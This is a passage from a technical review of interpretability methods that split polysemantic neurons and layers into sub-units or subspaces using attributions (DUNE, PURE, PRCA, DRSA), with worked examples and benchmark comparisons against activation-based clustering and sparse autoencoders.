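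5. Average the vectors in each cluster, weighted by these probabilities, and rescale the average to length 1. The result, r, represents one concept.
6. Create one sub-unit per concept, and divide the neuron's weights and bias among the sub-units.
7. Add up the sub-units to get back the neuron's original value before its activation function.

The sixth step requires a rule for deciding which sub-unit gets which weight. For each earlier neuron j, the method compares the size of entry j in all the representatives. A set S of concepts wins the weight if

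ρ × (smallest |rⱼ| among the concepts in S) > (largest |rⱼ| among the others)

The smallest set of top-scoring concepts that satisfies this condition shares the weight equally. If no set satisfies it, all sub-units share the weight equally. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, wolves and violins, and the entries for fur are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, dogs alone don't satisfy the condition, because half of 0.8 is 0.4, which is less than 0.7. Dogs and wolves together do, because half of 0.7 is 0.35, which is more than 0.1. The dog and wolf sub-units then each get half of the weight for fur, and the violin sub-unit gets none.

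The neuron for whiskers, chrome and round shapes shows the whole procedure. For simplicity, let each concept have just one photograph. The cat photograph has earlier activations of 2, 0 and 1, and the car photograph has 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying by the weights 2, 3 and 1, and then rescaling to length 1, gives:

- cat: (4, 0, 1), which becomes (0.97, 0, 0.24)
- car: (0, 3, 1), which becomes (0, 0.95, 0.32)

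With ρ = 0.5, the cat sub-unit wins whiskers, because 0.49 is more than 0, and the car sub-unit wins chrome in the same way. For round shapes, the car sub-unit has the larger entry, but half of its 0.32 is 0.16, which is less than the cat sub-unit's 0.24. Neither sub-unit wins, so each gets half the weight. If ρ were 0.9, the car sub-unit would win round shapes too.

The table compares this result with the split by Hesse and colleagues, assuming that their rule also treats round shapes as shared:

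| Weights | Whiskers | Chrome | Round shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| With a residual: cat channel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| With a residual: car channel | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| With a residual: residual channel, subtracted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without a residual: cat sub-unit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Without a residual: car sub-unit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The bias is divided in proportion to the average share of the weights that each sub-unit received. The cat sub-unit has all of whiskers, none of chrome and half of round shapes, which averages to one half. The car sub-unit also averages one half, so each gets a bias of −0.5. The sub-units then produce these values:

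| Photograph | Earlier activations | Original value | Cat sub-unit | Car sub-unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat sitting on a car | 2, 1, 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Dinner plate | 0, 0, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Close-up of whiskers | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The image of a cat sitting on a car no longer has to count as only a cat or only a car, because the sub-units show how much each concept contributed. The result for the plate is less satisfying, because the sub-units share the weight for round shapes and both respond weakly to it, even though it is neither a cat nor a car.

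The close-up shows why the activation function must come after the sum. The original value is 1, and the sub-units add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If each sub-unit had its own ReLU, the −0.5 would become 0 and the total would be 1.5, changing what the network does. The sub-units must therefore be able to go negative, and most of them are active to some degree on any input. *DUNE* acknowledges that this may make them harder to interpret than the latents of a sparse autoencoder, few of which are active at once.

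### What an exact sum does and doesn't guarantee

The sub-units add up to the original value on every input, including inputs that the clustering never used. This helps anyone who wants to study or edit a network without first changing its behavior. But any division of the weights and bias has this property, even a random one, so the evidence that the sub-units mean something has to come from tests of their meaning. *DUNE* includes a random division as a control, and the random sub-units were much less coherent than the clustered ones.

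The method picks the margin ρ separately for each neuron from 20 values between 0.05 and 1, choosing the one that best makes each sub-unit respond to its own cluster and not to the others. In one test on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the chosen values covered the whole range. Setting ρ to 1 for every neuron made the sub-units' top images clearly less coherent. At that setting, each weight goes entirely to the concept with the larger entry, even if the difference is tiny.

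Unlike PURE, HDBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself, but that number depends on two settings the user chooses. These are the smallest allowed cluster size, normally 1,000 places, and the number of places to collect, which was 400,000 in the main DINOv2 experiment. To make comparisons with sparse autoencoders fair, the researchers adjusted these settings until the total number of sub-units was close to a target, such as eight times the number of neurons. We therefore can't use the number of sub-units to determine how many meanings a neuron has, just as we couldn't use the distance threshold of O'Mahony and colleagues.

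One neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, responds to both web styling and conversational prose. The method split it into 24 sub-units. Automatically generated descriptions of eight of them include font styles, file paths in programming, the Middle East, and dates in error logs. These sub-units are more specific than the whole neuron, but it is unclear whether 24 is the right number.

So far, the method works for linear layers and for convolutions that look at one position at a time. It also handles each neuron separately, so sub-units of different neurons can represent the same concept. Processing one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor, though this only has to be done once and the implementation was not optimized for speed.

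### Directions for reading and directions for writing

A sub-unit's incoming weights form a direction in the layer below. In the example, the cat direction is (2, 0, 0.5) and the car direction is (0, 3, 0.5), and they sum to the neuron's original weights, (2, 3, 1). The split thus replaces the neuron's single input direction with several.

It does not do the same for the neuron's own layer, where all the sub-units feed the same neuron and later layers receive only their sum. Later layers can't respond to the cat part differently from the car part unless other neurons provide the information.

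The concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues, by contrast, are directions in the neuron's own layer that include the other neurons active for apples or for sports. Removing a concept vector therefore changes many neurons at once, while suppressing a sub-unit removes one cause of a single neuron's activity. The two kinds of split can affect the network quite differently, even when they sort a neuron's top images into the same groups.

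## Which separates a neuron's concepts better?

Attributions separate a neuron's concepts better than activations on some neurons and worse on others. Suppose a layer contains a polysemantic neuron, k, whose value is fur plus lines, and three neurons that respond only to fur, only to lines and only to sky. The layer below has its own neurons for fur, lines and sky, which feed k with weights of 1, 1 and 0. Four photographs all give k a value of 2:

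| Photograph | Activations in k's layer (k, fur, lines, sky) | Attributions of k (fur, lines, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Dog under an open sky | 2, 2, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Railings indoors | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Railings under an open sky | 2, 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 0 |

K-means looks for the clusters that minimize the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's center. If it groups the activations by concept, the center of the two dog photographs is (2, 2, 0, 1.5), and each photograph is 1.5 away from it. The two railing photographs are also 1.5 away from their center, so the total is 4 × 1.5² = 9. If it groups the activations by sky, the center of the two indoor photographs is (2, 1, 1, 0). Each photograph then differs from its center by 1 in fur and by 1 in lines, so its squared distance is 2 and the total is 4 × 2 = 8. K-means therefore sorts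 the photographs by sky, which has no effect on k. The attributions leave out the sky, so grouping them by concept gives a total of 0.

The result for activations depends on how much the sky varies. If its strength is s instead of 3, grouping by concept gives a total of s², while grouping by sky still gives 8. Clustering activations therefore gives the right clusters when s is below about 2.8.

Activations work better in the case described earlier, where k gets all its input from one neuron that already combines both concepts. The attributions are identical for all four photographs, but the fur and lines neurons in k's own layer still differ between dogs and railings, so k-means on activations can separate the two if the sky is weak enough. With a sky of strength 2, grouping by concept gives a total of 4, which is lower than the 8 from grouping by sky.

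### The test on ResNets

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They clustered each neuron's top images with k-means, once using PURE's attribution vectors and once using the activations of the neuron's own layer. They then measured how similar the images in each cluster looked.

To measure the separation, the researchers used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, and similar images tend to have nearby vectors. The researchers cropped every image to the part relevant to the neuron and measured the distance between the CLIP vectors of each pair of crops. In a good split, distances are small within clusters and large between them. For reference, they also clustered the crops directly with DINOv2 and treated the result as an ideal visual separation.

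PURE's clusters were better separated than the activation-based ones in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. In ResNet-101, with two clusters, PURE came close to DINOv2. Using more clusters generally reduced the distances within clusters, but often reduced the distances between them too. Dreyer and colleagues interpret this to mean that most neurons have roughly one meaning, so extra clusters only divide similar inputs.

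In a second experiment, the researchers compared distances between images directly, without clustering. For each neuron's 50 top images, they measured the distance between every pair using CLIP, attributions and activations. In all three networks, the attribution distances again correlated significantly more strongly with the CLIP distances than the activation distances did. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain objects such as airplanes and boats. These objects affected the activation distances, as the sky did in the example, even though the neuron does not respond to them.

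### Neurons on which each method fails

Activation-based clustering went wrong on several ResNet-50 neurons whose top images came largely from one class. These included neuron 143 (custard apples), neuron 385 (shoji, or Japanese paper screens), neuron 614 (lacewings) and neuron 1055 (buckeyes). Images from the same class share so many features that they formed one cluster, and everything else ended up in the other. The clusters for neuron 1147 were noisy because most of its images came from different classes, so their activations had little in common.

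PURE failed on two of the same neurons, 1055 and the lacewing neuron mentioned earlier, for much the same reason. Ignoring irrelevant parts of an image doesn't help when the relevant parts are almost the same in a large share of the images. Dreyer and colleagues chose these neurons as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often either method fails.

In other cases the problem seems to be CLIP. Neuron 271 appears to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills. Neuron 1032 responds to lines that spread out from a center, but CLIP groups the images by the objects they show. CLIP measures whether images look alike or show similar objects, while a neuron may respond to a property that different kinds of objects share. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate images that look different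 or images that the model treats differently.

CLIP's bias toward objects probably doesn't explain PURE's lead, since it puts PURE at a disadvantage on neurons like these. But because of this bias, a method could score well by sorting images into object classes, even when the neuron doesn't distinguish between those classes.

Hesse and colleagues avoided CLIP by measuring their new channels' responses to validation images, but they used class labels both to split a channel and to decide which responses counted as correct. They also didn't test an activation-based method, so their results can't show which approach is better.

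### How much the test favors attributions

The way Dreyer and colleagues made the crops is a more serious concern. They used LRP to trace a neuron's activation back to the pixels, smoothed the result, and cropped the image to the area where the attribution was above 1% of its maximum. PURE and the crops therefore both leave out whatever receives little attribution. If the sky wrongly received little attribution for a neuron that responds to sky, PURE would ignore the sky, the crop might cut it off, and CLIP would not detect the mistake.

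It is hard to say how much this matters. The 1% threshold is low, so the crops probably keep most of what affects the neuron. Some cropping is also reasonable, because CLIP would otherwise penalize a method for ignoring the background. A fairer test would choose the crops without using attributions, for example by taking a fixed-size patch around the position where the neuron is most active.

The difference between the methods may also be due more to position than to attribution. O'Mahony and colleagues average activations over the whole image, including parts far from whatever activated the neuron. Attributions computed from a neuron's strongest position cover only the part of the layer below that feeds that position. If the dog is at the bottom of the photograph and the sky at the top, the activation vector at the dog's position may carry very little information about the sky. Clustering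 these local activation vectors might then work well without a backward pass.

Dreyer and colleagues did not include this control. Their results suggest it might narrow the gap, since activations disagreed with CLIP especially when the relevant feature took up a small part of the image.

The test also used only part of O'Mahony and colleagues' method. It replaced their distance threshold with plain k-means, using a fixed number of clusters, and had no step to remove outliers or small clusters. Using the same algorithm for activations and attributions makes them easier to compare, but the result doesn't measure how well the full method performs.

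### A comparison without whole-image averages

*DUNE* lists both PURE and the method of O'Mahony and colleagues as ways to get more coherent parts from a neuron, but its benchmark doesn't score either. The closest evidence comes from its ablations, which are experiments that replace one component of a method to see how much it matters. These used the last layer of DINOv2 and worked with tokens, which correspond to small patches of an image, so there was no averaging over the whole picture. (A transformer does pass information between tokens, so a token's activations can still reflect other parts of the image.)

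The researchers clustered either raw activations or attributions. For activations, they used the cluster centers as directions, and a direction's value was its dot product with the activation vector. For attributions, they divided each neuron's weights among sub-units, as described earlier. As a control, they also divided the weights at random. They scored the results in three ways:

- **Judges' rank.** Three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, compare the top images of two units and choose the more coherent set. The majority decides.
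- **C-Score.** For each of a unit's 100 top images, the researchers take the model's own activation vector at the place where the unit is most active. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, with more weight on the strongest activations.
- **SIM@1.** This measures how well a concept predicts a unit's activations, including weaker ones.

| Clustering applied to | Algorithm | Judges' rank | C-Score | SIM@1 |
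|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | k-means | 5 | 78.6 | 27.3 |
| Activations | HDBSCAN | 3 | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| Attributions | k-means | 2 | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Attributions | HDBSCAN | 1 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Nothing (random division) | – | 4 | 35.7 | 13.4 |

Attributions do better on the judges' ranking and on SIM@1, but activations have much higher C-Scores. *DUNE* explains the C-Scores by noting that the activation-based directions are averages of vectors from the same space where the score measures similarity. PURE's crops had the opposite problem, because they made the evaluation rely on attributions.

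The judges ranked k-means on activations below the random division, although k-means had more than twice the C-Score. The ranking and the C-Score therefore don't measure the same kind of coherence. The ranking gives only an order, so the units in third, fourth and fifth place may have been close.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the difference can't all be attributed to the choice of data. The activation-based directions belong to the layer itself and use dot products, while the sub-units take input from the layer below through the neuron's own weights. Still, two of the three measures agree with PURE's test, in a very different network and without attribution-based crops.

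The scores are also sensitive to the clustering settings. In a separate experiment with about four sub-units per neuron, reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6 and lowered the C-Score from 62.7 to 58.0. Compressing the attribution vectors to fewer dimensions with UMAP, instead of reducing the cluster size, raised SIM@1 to 39.2 and lowered the C-Score to 54.2. *DUNE* describes the method as robust to these choices, which is fair for the C-Score, but SIM@1 changed by more than the gap between activations and attributions in the table above.

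### Sub-units and sparse autoencoders

The main benchmark in *DUNE* compares its sub-units with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other ways to re-describe a whole layer. These are some of the results for the last layer of ViT-B/16, an image transformer trained with labels. Apart from the original neurons, each method had about eight times as many units as the layer has neurons:

| Units | Judges' rank (of 12) | C-Score | SIM@1 | Activation variance recovered |
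|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 10 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 12 | 31.8 | 6.1 | 99.99% |
| TopK SAE | 4 | 54.5 | 34.1 | 87.0% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 32.8 | 89.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | 2 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 79.8% |
| Attribution-based sub-units | 1 | 71.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

The sub-units score high on coherence and also recover the activations exactly, a combination none of the SAEs achieve. The Archetypal SAE has a slightly higher SIM@1, but its score varied so much across three runs (a standard deviation of 7.9) that the difference means little. An earlier version of the paper, with fewer competing methods, reports how often the judges preferred each method. On this model, the sub-units won 78% of their comparisons and the Archetypal SAE won 61%. On DINOv2, the figures were 67% and 62%.

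The Archetypal SAE's reconstruction errors had little effect on classification. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy from 85.1% to 84.9%.

The sub-units also don't lead in every setting. With about four units per neuron in DINOv2, the judges preferred three kinds of SAE to the sub-units. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the sub-units again came fourth. Their SIM@1 was 18.5, compared with 18.2 for the original neurons and 33.0 for the Matching Pursuit SAE.

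The sub-units have the advantage of varying little between runs. Across runs on the same DINOv2 data, matched directions had an average similarity of 92% for the sub-units and between 13% and 87% for the SAEs. SAE training starts from random values, whereas the sub-units have no random start. The sub-units still vary slightly because small rounding differences in the clustering software can change how many clusters it finds.

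SAEs also differ from the sub-units by covering a whole layer at once and having to be sparse. The scores reflect all of these differences together, so they don't show that attributions are better than activations in general.

### Results in a language model

The results for language models are more mixed. *DUNE* tested the sub-units on layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M with four measures. AutoInterp tests whether a language model's explanation of a unit predicts where the unit is active in new text, and simulation tests whether it predicts how strongly the unit is active. In the intruder test, a language model has to find the passage that doesn't belong among four others that activate the unit. The embedding test checks whether a separate text model can tell activating passages from others.

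| Measure | Original neurons | Sub-units | Best SAE on that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Simulation | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Intruder | 20.3 | 20.8 | 29.1 |
| Embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 83.0 |

On the intruder test, guessing among five passages would give a score of 20, so the passages for the sub-units were about as hard to tell apart as those for the original neurons. This is probably because sub-units are slightly active on most inputs, and under the standard rules a passage can count as activating even if the unit responds weakly.

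Which method scores better depends largely on the minimum activation required. With a threshold of 75% of a unit's observed maximum, the sub-units' intruder score rose to 38.3, compared with 42.6 for the best SAE. With a threshold of 25%, the sub-units' AutoInterp score reached 85.5, the highest of any method. The sub-units therefore look coherent when they are strongly active, but much less so when they are weakly active.

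These tests also had no baseline that clustered a neuron's activations, and Foote's comparison in GPT2-small was inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether attributions have the same advantage in language models as in the image models.

### Neurons with only one concept

When Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods, they split every neuron, including the many that seem to have only one meaning. K-means can make splitting even those neurons look successful. For example, four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced and form no real groups, but k-means with two clusters puts 0 and 1 together and 2 and 3 together. The average distance is then 1 within the clusters and 2 between them, compared with 1.67 for all pairs before the split.

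This affects both methods equally, so it doesn't explain why attributions did better. But since most neurons gained little from being split, an average over all of them mainly measures how well each method sorts variations on a single concept, such as different views of a dog. Comparing the methods only on neurons with several meanings would be more informative, but that requires a way to find those neurons.

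Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose such a measure. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, turn them into CLIP vectors, and run k-means with two to five clusters. The patches are centered on the position where the neuron is most active, so unlike PURE's crops they don't depend on attributions. The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores:

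- **S, separation.** This is the average silhouette, which for each patch is (b − a) / max(a, b). Here a is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The number of clusters with the highest value wins.
- **Q, agreement with labels.** This measures how much knowing a patch's cluster reveals about the class of the image it came from.
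- **D, distinctness.** CLIP compares each cluster's average with 1,602 short text descriptions. The score is the gap between the best match and the second best, averaged over the clusters.

Each score can be above zero by chance. The four evenly spaced points, for example, have an average silhouette of 0.47. Gupta and Kumar therefore compute each score again on 20 randomized versions of the data, known as a null distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They convert the original score x into a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the three results:

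index = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂, where x̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/σ))

A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, so a neuron with no structure should have an index of about 0.5³ = 0.125. A high index requires all three scores to be well above chance. One ResNet-50 channel with a high index has one cluster of column-like structures and one of foliage. Another channel, which responds consistently to dogs' faces, has a lower index.

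Comparing a split with chance is a good idea, but the null for S doesn't work as described. Gupta and Kumar randomize the data by rotating all of a neuron's patch vectors together. A rotation preserves every distance, so it also preserves the silhouette. The four points on a line still have a silhouette of 0.47 after the line is rotated. Apart from small differences in where k-means starts, the randomized data should score the same as the real data, and every neuron should get an Ŝ of about 0.5.

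Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report that Ŝ perfectly separates real neurons from randomized ones in the network's last block, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a random real neuron scores higher than a random null one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The procedure in the paper can't produce this result. The paper also reports two different AUROCs for the full index on the same block, 0.987 in one place and 0.599 in another. A better null would draw the points from a single cloud with the same overall spread as the real patches, to show how well k-means can split a neuron that has no separate groups.

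The other two scores have different weaknesses. The null for Q is sound, because shuffling the cluster assignments breaks their connection to the classes. But Q can be high for a neuron that detects dogs in general, if its clusters match different breeds. D measures whether each cluster has one clear description, but not whether the descriptions differ, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could get a high score.

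This also makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that the index is much higher in the last block of ResNet-50 than in the block before it. Later layers tend to represent whole objects and their parts, which match class labels and short descriptions better than textures do. Q and D could therefore rise even if the neurons were no more polysemantic.

Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters by editing images. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the patch of an image that most activated the neuron. A replacement from the same cluster increased the neuron's activation by 0.15 on average, relative to its usual range, while one from the neuron's other cluster reduced it significantly. They see this as evidence that the clusters are real. The reduction is a little surprising because the patches in both clusters are among those that activate the neuron most, so a polysemantic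 neuron should respond well to either. Activation may have fallen because the new patch didn't fit the rest of the image.

The index is meant to help researchers quickly find neurons worth analyzing with methods such as PURE, but its rankings are not yet stable enough for this. The ranking based on 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking based on 50. D scores computed with two different CLIP text encoders had a correlation of 0.21.

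## What changes when a whole layer's directions are chosen by their effect on later layers?

The attribution-based methods so far split one neuron at a time, so researchers must first decide which neurons are worth splitting. They can instead replace all of a layer's axes at once with new directions, each a mixture of neurons, chosen by their effect on the rest of the network. This requires downstream attributions instead of upstream ones. It also allows a cleaner comparison with activation-based methods, because researchers can remove the gradient information from the formula without changing anything else.

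### The relevance of a direction

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, start from a class score, such as an image classifier's score for "basketball", and attribute it to a layer in the middle of the network. For each image they keep two vectors. One is the activation vector, a. The other is the context vector, c, whose entries measure how strongly the class score responds to each neuron. Its definition depends on the attribution method:

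- With gradient times activation, c is the derivative of the class score with respect to each neuron.
- With integrated gradients and a zero baseline, c is the average of that derivative along the path from zero.
- With LRP, each entry of c is the neuron's relevance divided by its activation, or zero if the neuron is off.

The researchers also build an approximate context vector from Shapley values, which average a neuron's contribution over many possible orders of switching the neurons on.

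Multiplying a neuron's activation by its entry in c gives its attribution. The researchers call the corresponding score for a direction u of length 1 its relevance:

R = (u · a) × (u · c)

Several perpendicular directions together span a subspace, which contains every vector one can build from them. If the directions are the columns of a matrix U, the relevance of the subspace is the sum of their relevances:

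R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

When there are as many perpendicular directions as neurons, the directions' relevances add up to the same total as the neurons' attributions. Chormai and colleagues can therefore insert a "virtual layer" that rotates the activations onto the new axes and back without changing the network's output.

### Choosing the most relevant direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find a layer's main directions from activations alone. It normally subtracts the average activation vector first, but the uncentered version skips this step and picks the perpendicular directions along which the activations have the largest average squared values. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) instead picks the perpendicular directions with the largest average relevance.

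Both problems have exact solutions. The directions are the top eigenvectors of a matrix, meaning the directions that the matrix stretches the most. For uncentered PCA the matrix is E[aaᵀ], and for PRCA it is

E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

Here acᵀ is the table of products of every entry of a with every entry of c, and E is the average over the data.

Consider a layer of two neurons and two inputs, with activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The output equals the second neuron, so c is (0, 1) for both inputs. The two matrices are:

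| | First row | Second row | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentered PCA | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | First neuron |
| PRCA | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | Second neuron |

PCA picks the first neuron because its values are large. PRCA picks the second, because nothing later in the network uses the first.

This result depends on the first neuron's activation averaging zero. If both inputs instead have activations (3, 1), the PRCA matrix has rows (0, 3) and (3, 2), and its top direction u is about (0.58, 0.81). The first neuron gets a weight of 0.58 even though it has no effect on the output. The direction's relevance is 2.57 × 0.81 = 2.1, although the whole layer's relevance is only 1. It is this high because the first neuron makes u · a large while the second makes u · c large. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −1.1, so the two add up to the layer's relevance of 1.

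PRCA can therefore pick up things that are present in nearly every image, as the averages of O'Mahony and colleagues do, and subtracting the average activations first would again help. In the VGG16 classifier, whose activations are never negative, a single PRCA direction had an average relevance of 44.7 with Shapley values, compared with 17.2 for the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that such excesses arise because other directions inhibit the class score, so leaving them out raises the total. Both this inhibition and the things present in nearly every image may contribute.

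### Dividing a class score among several subspaces

PRCA looks for the largest total relevance, so it has no reason to separate a basketball from the players. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into a chosen number of perpendicular subspaces, and looks for a division in which each subspace is highly relevant to some of the data. It scores a division in three steps:

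1. Compute the relevance of every subspace for every activation vector, and replace negative values with zero.
2. For each subspace, average the squares of its relevances and take the square root. This rewards a subspace for a few very high values.
3. Average the square roots of the subspaces' results and square that average. This penalizes divisions in which some subspaces have almost no relevance.

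Suppose there are two images and two subspaces, and the relevances always add up to 8:

| Division | Subspace 1 (image 1, image 2) | Subspace 2 (image 1, image 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per image | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.8 |
| Both subspaces share both images | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| One subspace takes everything | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 |

DRSA has no exact solution, so the algorithm starts from a random set of perpendicular axes and improves the score step by step. The researchers keep the best of three runs.

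For the class "basketball" in VGG16, the four subspaces correspond to the court, the players' outfits, their faces, and the ball. The layer has 512 channels, so each subspace has 128 dimensions and has room for many features. DRSA therefore splits a class score into a few broad parts rather than giving each feature its own direction.

These parts can still be useful. VGG16 wrongly relies on Chinese-character watermarks to recognize cartons, because many carton photographs in its training data have them. One of the four subspaces for "carton" captured the watermark. The relevance of that subspace distinguished images in which the classifier relied on the watermark from other images, with an AUROC of 0.91. A method that clusters ordinary attribution maps reached 0.84.

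The researchers then added watermarks to a quarter of the images from four similar classes, such as envelopes and crates, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but someone had to make those images first.

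### Taking the gradients out of the formula

Replacing c with a makes the relevance of a subspace equal to the squared length of the activation vector's projection onto it. PRCA then becomes uncentered PCA, and DRSA becomes an activation-based method that Chormai and colleagues call DSA. PURE's comparison used activations and attributions from different layers, whereas this one changes only c and keeps the layer, images, number of directions and objective the same.

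The researchers tested the methods on two versions of VGG16 (VGG16-TV and VGG16-ND) and a newer network, NFNet-F0, with 50 ImageNet classes. They also used a ResNet18 that recognizes types of places, with seven classes. For each class, they took activations at 20 random positions in each of 500 training images.

In the patch-flipping test, the researchers compute the relevance of the chosen direction for a new image and trace it back to the pixels, which gives each patch of 16 by 16 pixels a score. They remove the patches in order, starting with the most relevant, fill in the gaps from the surroundings, and record the class score as it falls. A faster fall means the direction points to parts of the image that the classifier uses. The result is the area under the curve of the class score, so lower is better.

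| Model and attribution method | Whole layer | Random direction | Most relevant channel | PCA | PRCA | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 | ±0.30 |
| VGG16-ND, LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 | ±0.28 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 | ±0.10 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 | ±0.29 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 | ±0.27 |
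| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 | ±0.42 |

PRCA has a lower score than PCA in every row. The advantage is large in the first three rows, about as large as the largest error with Shapley values, and much smaller than the error in ResNet18. Since both methods used the same classes, the differences may be more reliable than these errors suggest.

On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction. Its direction had a negative average relevance, meaning it counted against the class, so the removal order was probably close to backwards. PRCA also beat the single most relevant channel in every row, by a wide margin except in ResNet18. This fits the idea that the evidence for a class usually lies along a mixture of neurons.

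For DRSA, the researchers made one relevance map for each of four subspaces and removed patches from all four maps in parallel. A division into subspaces does well on this test if the maps highlight different parts of the image that all matter to the class score.

| Model and attribution method | Whole layer | Random division | DSA | DRSA | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16-TV, LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 | ±0.20 |
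| VGG16-ND, LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.53 | ±0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 | ±0.08 |
| VGG16-TV, Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 | ±0.25 |
| VGG16-ND, Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 2.64 | 2.45 | ±0.21 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 | ±0.40 |

With LRP, DRSA is clearly better than DSA on both versions of VGG16, and this held for most other layers and numbers of subspaces tested. On NFNet-F0 the two are tied. In the other three rows, the difference is no larger than the largest error.

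A random division is a fairer baseline than the undivided layer because it already does better. On VGG16-TV with LRP, DSA, which uses only activations, improves on the random division by 0.87, and adding the context vector gives another 0.39. Activations alone therefore account for about 70% of the total improvement. That share is 100% on NFNet-F0 and a little under half with Shapley values.

### Does the test favor relevance?

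PRCA and DRSA use attributions to choose directions, and the researchers also use attributions to order the patches they remove. This could give both methods an unfair advantage. But the score comes from running the classifier on the damaged images, so a direction with high relevance scores poorly if removing its patches barely changes the output.

The results suggest this safeguard works to some extent. On VGG16-TV with Shapley values, PRCA's direction had about twice the relevance of PCA's (44.7 against 21.8), but its patch-flipping score was only about 5% lower. On NFNet-F0, Chormai and colleagues also measured how well the relevance maps of the four subspaces separate, without changing the images. DRSA scored 1.94 and DSA 1.13, but patch-flipping showed no difference between them. Measures based on relevance alone therefore exaggerate the advantage of using gradients.

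Patch-flipping still favors these methods in another way, because it measures only evidence for the class. If PCA found a direction for something that the layer represents but the class score doesn't use, it would do badly on this test. That is fair if the aim is to explain the class score, but not if it is to find out what the layer represents. The DRSA test also relies on different features being in different places. In photographs of monarch butterflies, one subspace responded to white dots and another to the orange and black pattern on the wings. These overlap, so removing the patches for one also removes much of the other.

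The attribution method also matters. Chormai and colleagues used LRP and Shapley values because these had done best in an earlier round of patch-flipping. Plain gradient times activation had done worse on all three ImageNet models (7.08 on VGG16-TV, versus 5.78 for LRP). The main tests therefore used good context vectors, and simpler gradients might give a smaller advantage.

In a follow-up study, *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) used a test that doesn't use attributions to order anything. They trained small "student" networks to copy a large network's behavior on a few classes, such as types of truck. The students also had to match the large network's activations at several layers, but only within a chosen subspace. If the subspace contains what matters for these classes, the student should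 become more accurate.

| Classes to learn | PRCA (extended) | PCA | Random subspace | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94.7% | 94.3% | 94.6% | ±0.5 |
| Insects | 85.3% | 84.9% | 84.2% | ±0.7 |
| People | 60.9% | 59.3% | 57.7% | ±1.9 |
| Wading birds | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% | ±0.5 |
| Trucks | 89.1% | 88.9% | 86.3% | ±1.5 |
| Domestic cats | 73.1% | 75.1% | 71.7% | ±1.3 |

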